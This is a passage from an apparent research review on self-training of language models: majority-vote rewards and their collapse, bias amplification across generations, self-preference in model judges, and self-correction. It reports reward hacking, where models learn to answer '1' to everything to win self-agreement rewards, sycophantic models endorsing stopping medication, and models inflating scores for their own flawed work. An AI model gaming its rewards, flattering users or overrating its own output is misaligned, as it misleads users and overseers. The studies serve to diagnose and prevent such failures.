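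Qi and colleagues' larger models benefited more from self-training, but He and colleagues' larger models collapsed sooner. These results don't necessarily conflict. Qi and colleagues ran only a few rounds, in which a model's ability to judge solutions matters most, while He and colleagues measured how long a model could be rewarded for agreeing with itself before it learned the shortcut.

### Preventing collapse without an outside check

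Shafayat and colleagues stopped the collapse by having the original model produce all the pseudo-labels before training. Accuracy was about as good as with labels that changed during training. The model can no longer get a high reward by answering "1" to everything, because the labels don't change as the model does. However, every mistake in the original votes stays in the training data.

They also tried training only on the easiest third of DAPO. When they ranked the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself, which requires no correct answers, training stayed stable for three passes, and accuracy was comparable to training on correct answers for the whole set. But this selection also keeps any problem on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so the sycophantic model's answers about Sydney could pass as "easy".

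Another option is test-time self-training, in which the model trains on the questions it is about to answer. These question sets are usually small, which seems to protect against collapse. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. With few problems, the model's answers to each one soon agree, and the updates shrink towards zero before it finds a shortcut that works for all of them. However, the model also becomes certain of any wrong answers that won the vote.

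Several newer methods change how the vote affects training:

- Ye and colleagues block updates to the final answer itself and train only the reasoning before it. Across nine tests, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 29.5% to 43.3%, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. Reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still earns a high reward.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) withholds positive labels when the vote is split. Under a common way of scaling rewards, an answer that wins with 4 of 32 votes gets a push seven times as strong as one that wins with 28, so weak majorities can do disproportionate harm. A bias that produces a strong majority gets through.
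- Wang and colleagues make cautious updates when the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons, but they designed it to deal with sampling noise and leave bias alone.
- Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, hold a second vote after making the model temporarily unlearn its dominant answers. An answer must do well in both votes to become the label. This might overturn "Sydney" if the unlearning weakens the habit of agreeing with users, but not if the habit survives it.

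In *SpeCal*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to using a self-model. They examine the model's internal states while it writes a group of answers, because two groups with identical votes can come from very different internal processes. Training gives more weight to groups whose states vary in a moderately organised way, and to answers whose states fit the main patterns in the rest of the group. On mathematics tests, this beat the best other label-free methods by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But matching the other answers' states is still a kind of agreement, and a bias that affects all the answers could produce it.

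He and colleagues had more lasting success with a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, and its accuracy kept rising. They class this as an external reward because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution, although the model being trained still judged its own answers. Early in training, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they later recovered. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

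### Adding an outside check

Early stopping needs only a few correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the model from the training step that scored best on them. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same point. The correct answers affect only when training stops, not which answers it rewards, so errors can still become more entrenched before the peak.

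Other methods use the check to change the rewards. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains correct answers for selected problems and relies on votes for the rest. Collapse became much less severe when the selection drew on the true answers, but a developer choosing which answers to pay for wouldn't have those answers yet. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. The paper also found that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the vote is least reliable on the problems a developer most wants help with.

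In their survey of this research, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and reward hacking as it relies less on independent evidence. A method can fix one of these problems without fixing the other. Fixed labels, for example, prevent the "1" shortcut but don't correct any wrong majority answers.

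### What single-answer mathematics cannot show

Voting works unusually well in mathematics because wrong answers tend to scatter. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 40% of samples, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong numbers. The right answer wins with 40% of the vote, against 10% for each wrong one. But if the question is whether a user's claim is true, there is only one wrong answer, so when the model is right in 40% of samples, the wrong answer wins by 60% to 40%.

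He and colleagues note that many tasks also have no obvious way to count votes. Two essays or two pieces of advice are almost never identical, so someone has to define agreement. A model can judge the answers instead, but Qi and colleagues got much smaller gains when they trained on a broader set of questions that included proofs and open-ended science problems. The four-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 percentage points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another, but did not improve on GSM8K. They suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell plausible but flawed solutions from correct ones.

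Social biases are a further difficulty because a single answer may not reveal them. Suppose a model rates a job application 7 out of 10 when the applicant's name suggests a man, and 6 when the same application carries a woman's name. Either rating could be reasonable by itself, and all 32 samples might agree on it. The bias appears only when someone compares the two. Rewarding agreement would make both ratings more consistent and preserve the gap between them. This would be less obvious than a model answering "1" to everything, and stopping training early based on a mathematics test wouldn't help.

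Biases in reasoning can be just as hard to see. As with STaR, a reward for the final answer doesn't check the reasoning, so a model may reach the right number through a habit that fails on other problems, such as trusting any figure the user suggests. To find out how rewarding agreement affects that habit, a researcher would have to train and test the model on problems that include users' suggestions.

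## Experiments that follow a bias through successive models

To find out how self-training affects a trait or bias such as flattery, researchers repeat the training for several rounds and measure the trait in every model. In most of these experiments there is no reward, and each model only learns to imitate text that the previous one wrote. The results seem to conflict. Traits that researchers plant in a model usually fade or stay level, while biases that the model already had often grow.

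### Planted traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted seven traits in open-weight models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. The traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and "misalignment", which they planted with examples of reckless financial advice. A few examples of a trait were enough to produce a seed model that showed it. The seed model then generated the training data for the next model, which generated the data for the one after.

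GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded each model's answers to 12 questions. It scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100, and scored their coherence separately. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model.

The experiments covered three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers to users' everyday dilemmas, synthetic document fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO). In synthetic document fine-tuning, models write free-standing documents and are then trained on them, much as they might be if their text ended up on the web. In the SFT and document experiments, each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, so only the text could carry the trait forward.

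Only 12 of 270 document trials showed amplification. Under SFT, traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles. The word "idempotent" in the paper's title refers to this pattern, in which repeating the training changes nothing further.

The rare cases of growth depended on small details. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. In the document experiments, the largest model's traits grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

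Small samples are a likely reason. If a model shows a trait in 60% of its answers, the share in a batch of 30 answers will typically be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. In a batch of 1,000, it will be off by about 1.5 points. When each model trains on a small batch of the previous model's answers, the trait's share therefore drifts at random from one model to the next.

Roe and colleagues tested this fragility by repeating SFT runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats that started from the same seed model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the seed model. The second figure overstates the fragility, because many of the retrained seed models never picked up the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. Still, chance doesn't explain every case, since hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats that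 kept the same seed model.

When a trait did grow, the text usually degraded. The lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, and a hopeless one repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues see this degradation as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice it. But sycophancy only partly fit this pattern. In the few SFT runs where it grew, the praise became repetitive, but the answers stayed fluent and endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

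### Preference training that continues from the last model

DPO produced much more reliable growth. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial one. This imitates a company whose users always prefer the newest model, a preference the experiment assumed and didn't measure. Each cycle also started from the previous cycle's weights. The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Roe and colleagues call sycophancy a natural candidate for this kind of growth, because users may prefer agreeable answers, but they didn't include it in the DPO experiments.

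The growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model. It appeared only with a large data set and a constant learning rate, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

A bias can compound when each training cycle starts from the previous cycle's weights. Suppose a model flatters 20% of mistaken users, and one cycle of DPO doubles the odds of flattery. If each cycle continues from the last model, the rate rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% over five cycles. If each cycle restarts from the original model, the rate is 33% every time, because the doubling always applies to the initial 20%. DPO penalizes moving away from a reference model, but in these experiments the reference was the model that began each cycle, so the penalty never limited the total change across cycles.

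However, carrying the weights forward isn't enough by itself to make a bias grow. Roe and colleagues also ran document fine-tuning without restarts on a four-billion-parameter model and found no clear growth. With SFT on hopelessness, the mix of growth and decay was much the same with or without restarts.

Imitation doesn't consistently push a habit in either direction, so on average it leaves the habit's rate unchanged. But DPO pushes the model further from the rejected answers in every cycle, even when they differ only slightly from the chosen ones. The lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model before last instead of the initial one.

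Continual DPO also did less visible damage to the text. Coherence scores generally stayed fairly high, although sentences became very short in one run by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues consider it their most worrying setting, because a model can become much more biased and still appear to work.

### Political lean in news articles

An earlier experiment found that bias grew without any preference training. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of every article by continuing it 64 tokens at a time. The team trained the next model on these versions and continued the process for ten generations. To measure political lean, they trained a classifier on other articles from the same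 collection.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist, which leaves about 5% as left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced real articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and it reached 67.6% by the sixth generation before levelling off.

Some of the apparent shift could come from how the classifier labels low-quality text. The classifier was trained on human journalism, whereas GPT-2's articles were already repetitive at the start and largely incoherent by the tenth generation.

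Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that growing bias and model collapse have different causes. As evidence, they found that changes in the weights of 3,243 of GPT-2's 9,216 output neurons tracked changes in political lean, while 1,033 tracked changes in text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups. But about 364 would be in both by chance if the groups were unrelated, so the overlap is consistent with two independent processes but doesn't show that they tend to involve different neurons. The correlations also can't show that any of these neurons cause growing bias or collapse. Simulations reported in the version published in 2025 give the argument further support, because bias grows in them even without sampling error, the main driver of collapse.

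In a deployed system, users also affect the next data set. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied what happens if people whom a model serves badly stop using it. "Performative" refers to this kind of feedback, in which a model changes the data that it later learns from. The researchers had no access to real users' reactions, so they simulated them with a fixed schedule. In their news experiment, the disadvantaged group, defined as left-leaning, supplied 40% of the prompts at first and 22% after three rounds. (One sentence in the paper gives left-leaning articles a majority at the start, which contradicts this schedule.)

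Their measure of bias was the share of a model's continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning, on a test set split evenly between left and right. An unbiased model should score about 50%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training text in each round | Start | After three rounds, continuing from the last model | After three rounds, restarting each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 55.9% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
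| The model's own text | 55.9% | 71.4% | 64.9% |

Both rows use the same schedule of departing users. Real articles raised the share by only four or five points, so most of the 15-point rise in the continued loop came from training on the model's own text.

Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that user feedback makes bias grow faster, at least when each round continues from the last model, but one of their comparisons casts doubt on this. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when simulated users left, and to 74.6% when the mix of users stayed the same. A loop that reused its old prompts reached 70.6%. In that test, fresh prompts may have mattered more than departing users.

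They also tracked the gap in accuracy between easy school mathematics problems and hard olympiad ones. The gap shrank over the rounds, but the models were also getting worse at mathematics overall, so the smaller gap is not evidence that training corrected a bias.

### General ability and the structure of language

Other researchers have used similar loops to track more general properties. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) investigated why some studies of self-training report improvement while others report collapse. They used OLMo-2, a family of models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then continued training on them.

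The seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the researchers prompted it for text. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. These losses are small, but they appeared in every setting. When the smaller model trained for one round on a billion tokens of real text instead, its score rose to 60.6, so the training procedure didn't cause the losses.

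The researchers also used the smaller model to rank its own text by predictability, and trained on only a third of it. The average score never exceeded the original 59.9, whether they kept the most predictable third, the middle third or the least predictable third. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful self-training come from the prompts and filters that people design. Their results are compatible with this, but they didn't test any such design or measure a particular bias.

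Guo and colleagues made more specific predictions. They used theories of how human languages change to predict which features of English would disappear when two seven-billion-parameter models learned from their own text for ten generations. Every generation restarted from the same base model and trained on up to 50,000 passages. They report that all five predictions held:

- Rare constructions disappear before common ones. In Llama 2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter kept 88%.
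- Regular verb forms replace irregular ones. Their share in a set of 200 English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived.
- Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappear before purely grammatical ones. They lasted for an average of 4.2 generations, compared with 8.7.
- The link between a sentence's structure and its meaning becomes more systematic at first and then less so. Their measure of this went from 0.41 to 0.47 and then to 0.31.
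- The distribution of word frequencies changes, with an exponent that describes its steepness falling from 1.07 to 0.82. They interpret this as a narrowing of vocabulary, although a lower exponent also means that word frequencies are more even.

The fourth prediction best distinguishes their theory from ordinary model collapse, which would predict only decline. The second prediction is the most relevant to bias. The error in "wringed" goes in the same direction across many verbs, and it spread steadily even though every generation started from the same base model.

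### Why the results differ

Model size explains little of the disagreement. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2 models of 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters on their own output. The larger models collapsed into repetition sooner. Later experiments show no such trend. Nakamura and colleagues' two models declined by similar amounts, and Roe and colleagues found the same isolated cases of growth in models with 4 billion and 70 billion parameters.

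Whether the bias was planted or native to the model matters much more. Roe and colleagues' seed examples were like the starting data in iterated learning, whose influence fades as the chain drifts towards the learners' prior. Qwen3-4B scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness before they planted it, so a drift back towards the prior would look like the trait fading. A native bias is part of the prior, so restarting from the initial model brings it back every time. This would explain why restarts could keep a planted trait from growing but didn't stop the spread of regular verbs.

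Drift towards a prior can't fully explain these results, because some native biases grew beyond their original level. The share of GPT-2's articles that were right-leaning was 46.8% before any fine-tuning and 67.6% at its peak. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found something similar with gender and occupation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, and then on biographies it wrote itself. For each test biography, the model had to choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. A single score combines the differences in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, and a higher score means larger differences. The score was 10.3 for the original model and 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies.

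The experiment also compares restarting with continuing. In one version, the model completed the openings of real biographies. In another, it wrote new biographies after seeing three examples.

| | Score before self-training | Highest score | Score after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed openings, restarting | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Completed openings, continuing | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| New biographies, restarting | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
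| New biographies, continuing | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |

The bias grew in all four loops, so restarting didn't prevent it. Continuing led to a higher score than restarting with completed openings, but not with new biographies. In the loop that continued with new biographies, the score fell back as the model broke down. The model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. Scores in the other loops moved by as much as four points from one round to the next, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

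The bias also grew before general ability declined. After one round of completing openings with restarts, the bias score rose from 13.2 to 17.5 while the MMLU result didn't change. Proskurina and colleagues therefore warn that a developer who watches only standard tests could miss the change. This finding is harder to reconcile with Roe and colleagues' natural deterrent, because a native bias can apparently grow well before the text deteriorates.

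How a loop selects its training text also matters, and some selection is easy to overlook. Developers often generate text at a "temperature" below 1, which favours likely words. At a temperature of 0.8, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% will write it about 62% of the time. If each new model reproduces its predecessor's output exactly, the rate reaches about 98% after ten rounds, whereas at a temperature of 1 it would stay at 60%. Guo and colleagues used 0.8 by default. Wang, Wu and colleagues had GPT-2 generate text deterministically, which can turn a slight preference into a uniform one in a single round. Favouring likely words can't explain all the growth in bias, since Wang, Cai and colleagues generated their training text at a temperature of 1.

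Deliberately selecting training answers can strengthen or weaken a bias. Wang, Cai and colleagues also tried DPO on their news task, ranking the answers in each pair by coherence. After three rounds, each continuing from the previous model, the right-leaning share had fallen from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the text had become more coherent. Continual DPO therefore doesn't amplify every bias. The chosen and rejected answers differed in coherence here, whereas in Roe and colleagues' experiments they differed in the trait itself.

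In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a larger model scored the passages on how well they conveyed information, and the loop kept the best 70%. This held the share of regular verbs to 71% after ten generations, compared with 87% without a filter. It also kept the link between structure and meaning at 0.48, while keeping a random 70% left it at 0.33. So discarding text didn't help by itself, and the benefit came from the judgement of a model other than the one being trained.

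The remaining difference is whether real data are mixed in, and the effect depends on which data. When Wang, Wu and colleagues kept 10% of the real articles in every round, the right-leaning share at the tenth generation was 41.9%. When they repeated the experiment with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, which they count as a failure to prevent amplification. The text stayed readable in both experiments. Both results also fit a simpler description, in which the loop's output moved towards the real articles, a third of which were right-leaning in the first experiment and all of which were centrist in the second. Adding more real data won't remove the model's bias if the data share it.

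Text from another model is a poor substitute for real data. Wang, Cai and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write half of the training text for a smaller Qwen model, and the right-leaning share still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% over three rounds, perhaps because the two models lean the same way. Their most effective remedy on the news task was to generate several continuations of each article and favour fluent ones that resembled what the journalist had written next. They also took more of these continuations from the left-leaning group. This remedy requires the original article as an outside check, and knowledge of which group is becoming underrepresented.

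## Tests of whether models can find and learn from their own mistakes

When each model only imitates the previous one's text, the process includes no check for errors. A model that could find its own mistakes might revise its answers before training on them, or learn from the wrong ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error, and producing a correct answer. A model that overrates its own work may fail to detect wrong answers, which would make the other two abilities useless.

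### How models score their own drafts

In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises and scores it, and then rewrites it. It keeps the new version only if its own score has risen. This involves no training, but it uses the same kind of self-judgement as many self-training loops. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far such scores depart from true quality. If xᵢ is the model's score for answer i minus the true score, their two statistics are

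bias = average of xᵢ

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

where the sums cover all pairs of answers. The bias is positive if the model overrates its answers on average. The distance skewness is 0 if the overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 if the model overrates every answer by the same amount. It can reveal a lean that the average hides. If a model overrates three answers by 1 point and underrates a fourth by 3, its bias is zero but its distance skewness is 1/3.

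Xu and colleagues tested six models on translation, mathematics, and writing a text that includes about 30 given concepts. Their translation scale starts at 0 for a perfect translation and goes down to −25, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. For three of the models, a graduate student graded translations from Yoruba before refinement and after ten rounds of it:

| Model | Bias before | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after ten rounds |
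|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The student's grades showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations, though the translations did become more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic measure. GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as saying that they had developed it. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but left the mistake in place. GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

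Some of this growth in bias would happen even with a fair grader. Suppose a grader scores 11 equally good drafts, and its scores are right on average but typically off by 5 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high, because the top-scoring draft is usually one the grader overrated. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they picked the best of several samples, as self-rewarding training does. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one sample to 20.9 with the best of 32. Rising self-bias therefore means that the loop selects answers whose scores are too high, but it doesn't prove that the model favours its own work.

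Another of their experiments is better evidence of favouritism. Three models paraphrased another system's translations, with instructions to use their own style and not to improve the translations. The paraphrasing made the translations worse, but the models overestimated their quality by more than before.

Outside feedback reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues used a separate program that compared each translation with a reference and reported where the errors were and how serious they were, without correcting them. All three models' translations improved with this feedback. Once the program had located the error in the sentence about the mice, GPT-4 fixed it, and the score from human raters rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. Model size also helped, since the bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after five rounds while that of the two smaller ones kept growing.

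### Self-preference after controlling for quality

Researchers measure self-bias by comparing a model's scores with the truth, and self-preference by comparing how it treats its own output with how it treats equally good output from elsewhere. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. This suggested that models favour text because they recognise it as theirs, but a model that writes better summaries than its rivals would also be right to prefer its own. Later researchers therefore added an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, compares a model's verdicts with those of three outside judges.

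In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for the fact that a model often can't judge answers to a question it couldn't answer itself. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from a third model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

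On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62%. It would have given another model's wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 points were self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how a model would vote on another model's wrong answers removed 89.6% of the apparent bias. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery's news-summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'.

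The remaining tenth is unevenly spread. On the general-knowledge test, self-preference in the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily with model size, from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 at 72 billion, although the largest model had only 50 wrong answers to test.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated one another's choices from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. The study found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. When labels were added, selections described as "your own" scored about 4.9 on average and those described as another model's scored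 about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Developers can avoid this effect by leaving authorship out of the grading prompt.

Hiding authorship doesn't remove all self-preference when models judge ordinary text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each, with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a subset of 200 questions, showing the models' names reduced the average difference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Chae and colleagues' labels may have had a different effect because a model may not connect its product name with itself as it does the words "your own".

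Measuring bias by how often a model ranked its own answers above competing ones would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it first overall. The two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

Shared style or shared beliefs could explain these results. For example, a model that wrongly rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers for Ansari and colleagues, so the results can't show whether a model or the other seven came closer to the truth.

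In self-training, a wrong vote matters more than the reason for it. If a loop trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts, all of the 62% would do damage, including the 43 points that come from poor judgement. Pure favouritism may be harmless in some loops. The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues compared four of its own answers, so a fixed bonus for its own work would have cancelled out. The bonus would matter if a loop compared the model's answers with human ones, or kept every answer above a fixed score.

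### Revising answers without help

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision sometimes made their answers worse. More recent results vary widely between models and tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains much of this variation:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

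Whether revision improves a model's accuracy depends on its initial accuracy, the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the share of right answers that it spoils. If revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 percentage points and loses 3, for a net gain of 9. A model that starts at 90% gains 3 and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 1.5. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy when the initial accuracy is above about 86%.

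Zhang compared 29 open-weight models' answers before and after revision. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 17% to 43%, even though it made 19% of the model's right answers wrong. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length, revision corrected 27% of the wrong answers and made only 2.5% of the right ones wrong. But because the model started at 92% accuracy, it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and it ended up with four fewer right answers. Zhang's length limit cut off many of this model's reasoning traces, so it might do better with a higher limit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models.

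Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right, so a corrected answer doesn't show that the model found its error. The instruction to revise can also push a model to change its answer. Zhang tried five instructions on BoolQ, and the more forceful ones increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. The sycophantic model might be especially prone to this, because it could treat a request to reconsider as a sign that its answer was wrong.

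Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that unaided revision works best when answers are easy to check. On one such task, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to verify, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level academic test, the same model rose from 11% to only 13.5%. It gained 11 percentage points by correcting wrong answers but lost 8.5 by changing most of its right answers to wrong ones, so it seems to have been guessing again more than finding mistakes.

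### Overlooking an error because it is one's own

A model that leaves an error in place may not know better, or it may know better and not use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to tell these apart by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The "blind spot" is

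1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 50% of the time when the user made the error and 20% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 60%, the relative drop in accuracy. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A sycophantic model could have a small blind spot only because it would accept the user's errors as readily as its own.

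Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models' training data. The typical response in common collections of example responses contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction, while the typical response in two large collections written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170 of them. Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections, which cut its blind spot by 76%, even though the test errors were mathematical and very few of the training examples involved math.

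Planted errors make this comparison possible, but they may exaggerate the problem. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own natural errors when Tsui presented those errors as a user's. They missed most of their real errors wherever the errors appeared, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* suggests a related reason, that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix. In its tests, two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

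Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors. A version of Llama 3 70B trained on reasoning traces reached the right answer 92% of the time when the error was in its own solution and 89% when the same error was in the user's message. But a model can reach the right answer without correcting its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in grade-school mathematics solutions and had reasoning models continue the solutions. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer but left the error in the text in 55–78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

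Loops like STaR keep any reasoning that ends in the right answer, so they would train the next model on the uncorrected error. They also wouldn't capture whatever the model did internally to recover, because the text doesn't record it.

### Training on planted errors

If ordinary training data contain too few corrections, a developer could add some. Wu and colleagues tested this with three small models on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. A program wrote correct step-by-step solutions. In a fifth of them, it replaced between one and four of the correct steps with three new ones:

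1. a wrong step, such as an addition with a missing carry
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the original, correct step.

Ordinary fine-tuning on these solutions would also teach the model to write the wrong step. Wu and colleagues therefore masked that step by leaving it out of the training penalty. The model could still read the step, but it learned to produce only the admission and the correction.

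The method taught the models to repair planted errors. To test whether they could also repair real ones, the team collected solutions containing mistakes from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. They cut each solution off just after its first mistake and had the model trained on planted errors continue it.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
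| Qwen2.5, sudoku | Noticed the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

Accuracy on multiplication was less than 5 percentage points higher than with training on correct solutions alone. On sudoku, it was about 10 points higher for two of the models and no higher for the third.

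Wu and colleagues checked whether unrealistic planted errors could explain the difference in multiplication. They took 100 real errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted ones for the same step. In at least 95% of cases, one of the planted errors was identical to the real one. They conclude that the context makes the difference. A planted error falls on a random step, often one the model would have got right, so it clashes with what the model would have written, whereas a real error is a likely continuation because it falls where the model's own calculation goes wrong. This would also explain why Qwen2.5 wrote the same mistake again in a quarter of the multiplication problems where it failed to correct a real error.

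This result casts some doubt on Tsui's remedy. The fine-tuning that cut the blind spot by 76% used genuine corrections by another model, but Tsui measured the improvement on planted errors. The fine-tuning may help less with mistakes a model makes by itself.

Planted errors could differ even more from real ones when the real errors come from a bias. A developer could plant "Sydney" as Australia's capital in replies to users who never mentioned Sydney, and train the model to correct the error. The model would probably learn this quickly, because it already tends to answer "Canberra" in those conversations, but it would get no practice at resisting a user who insists the answer is Sydney.

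### Training on the model's own attempts

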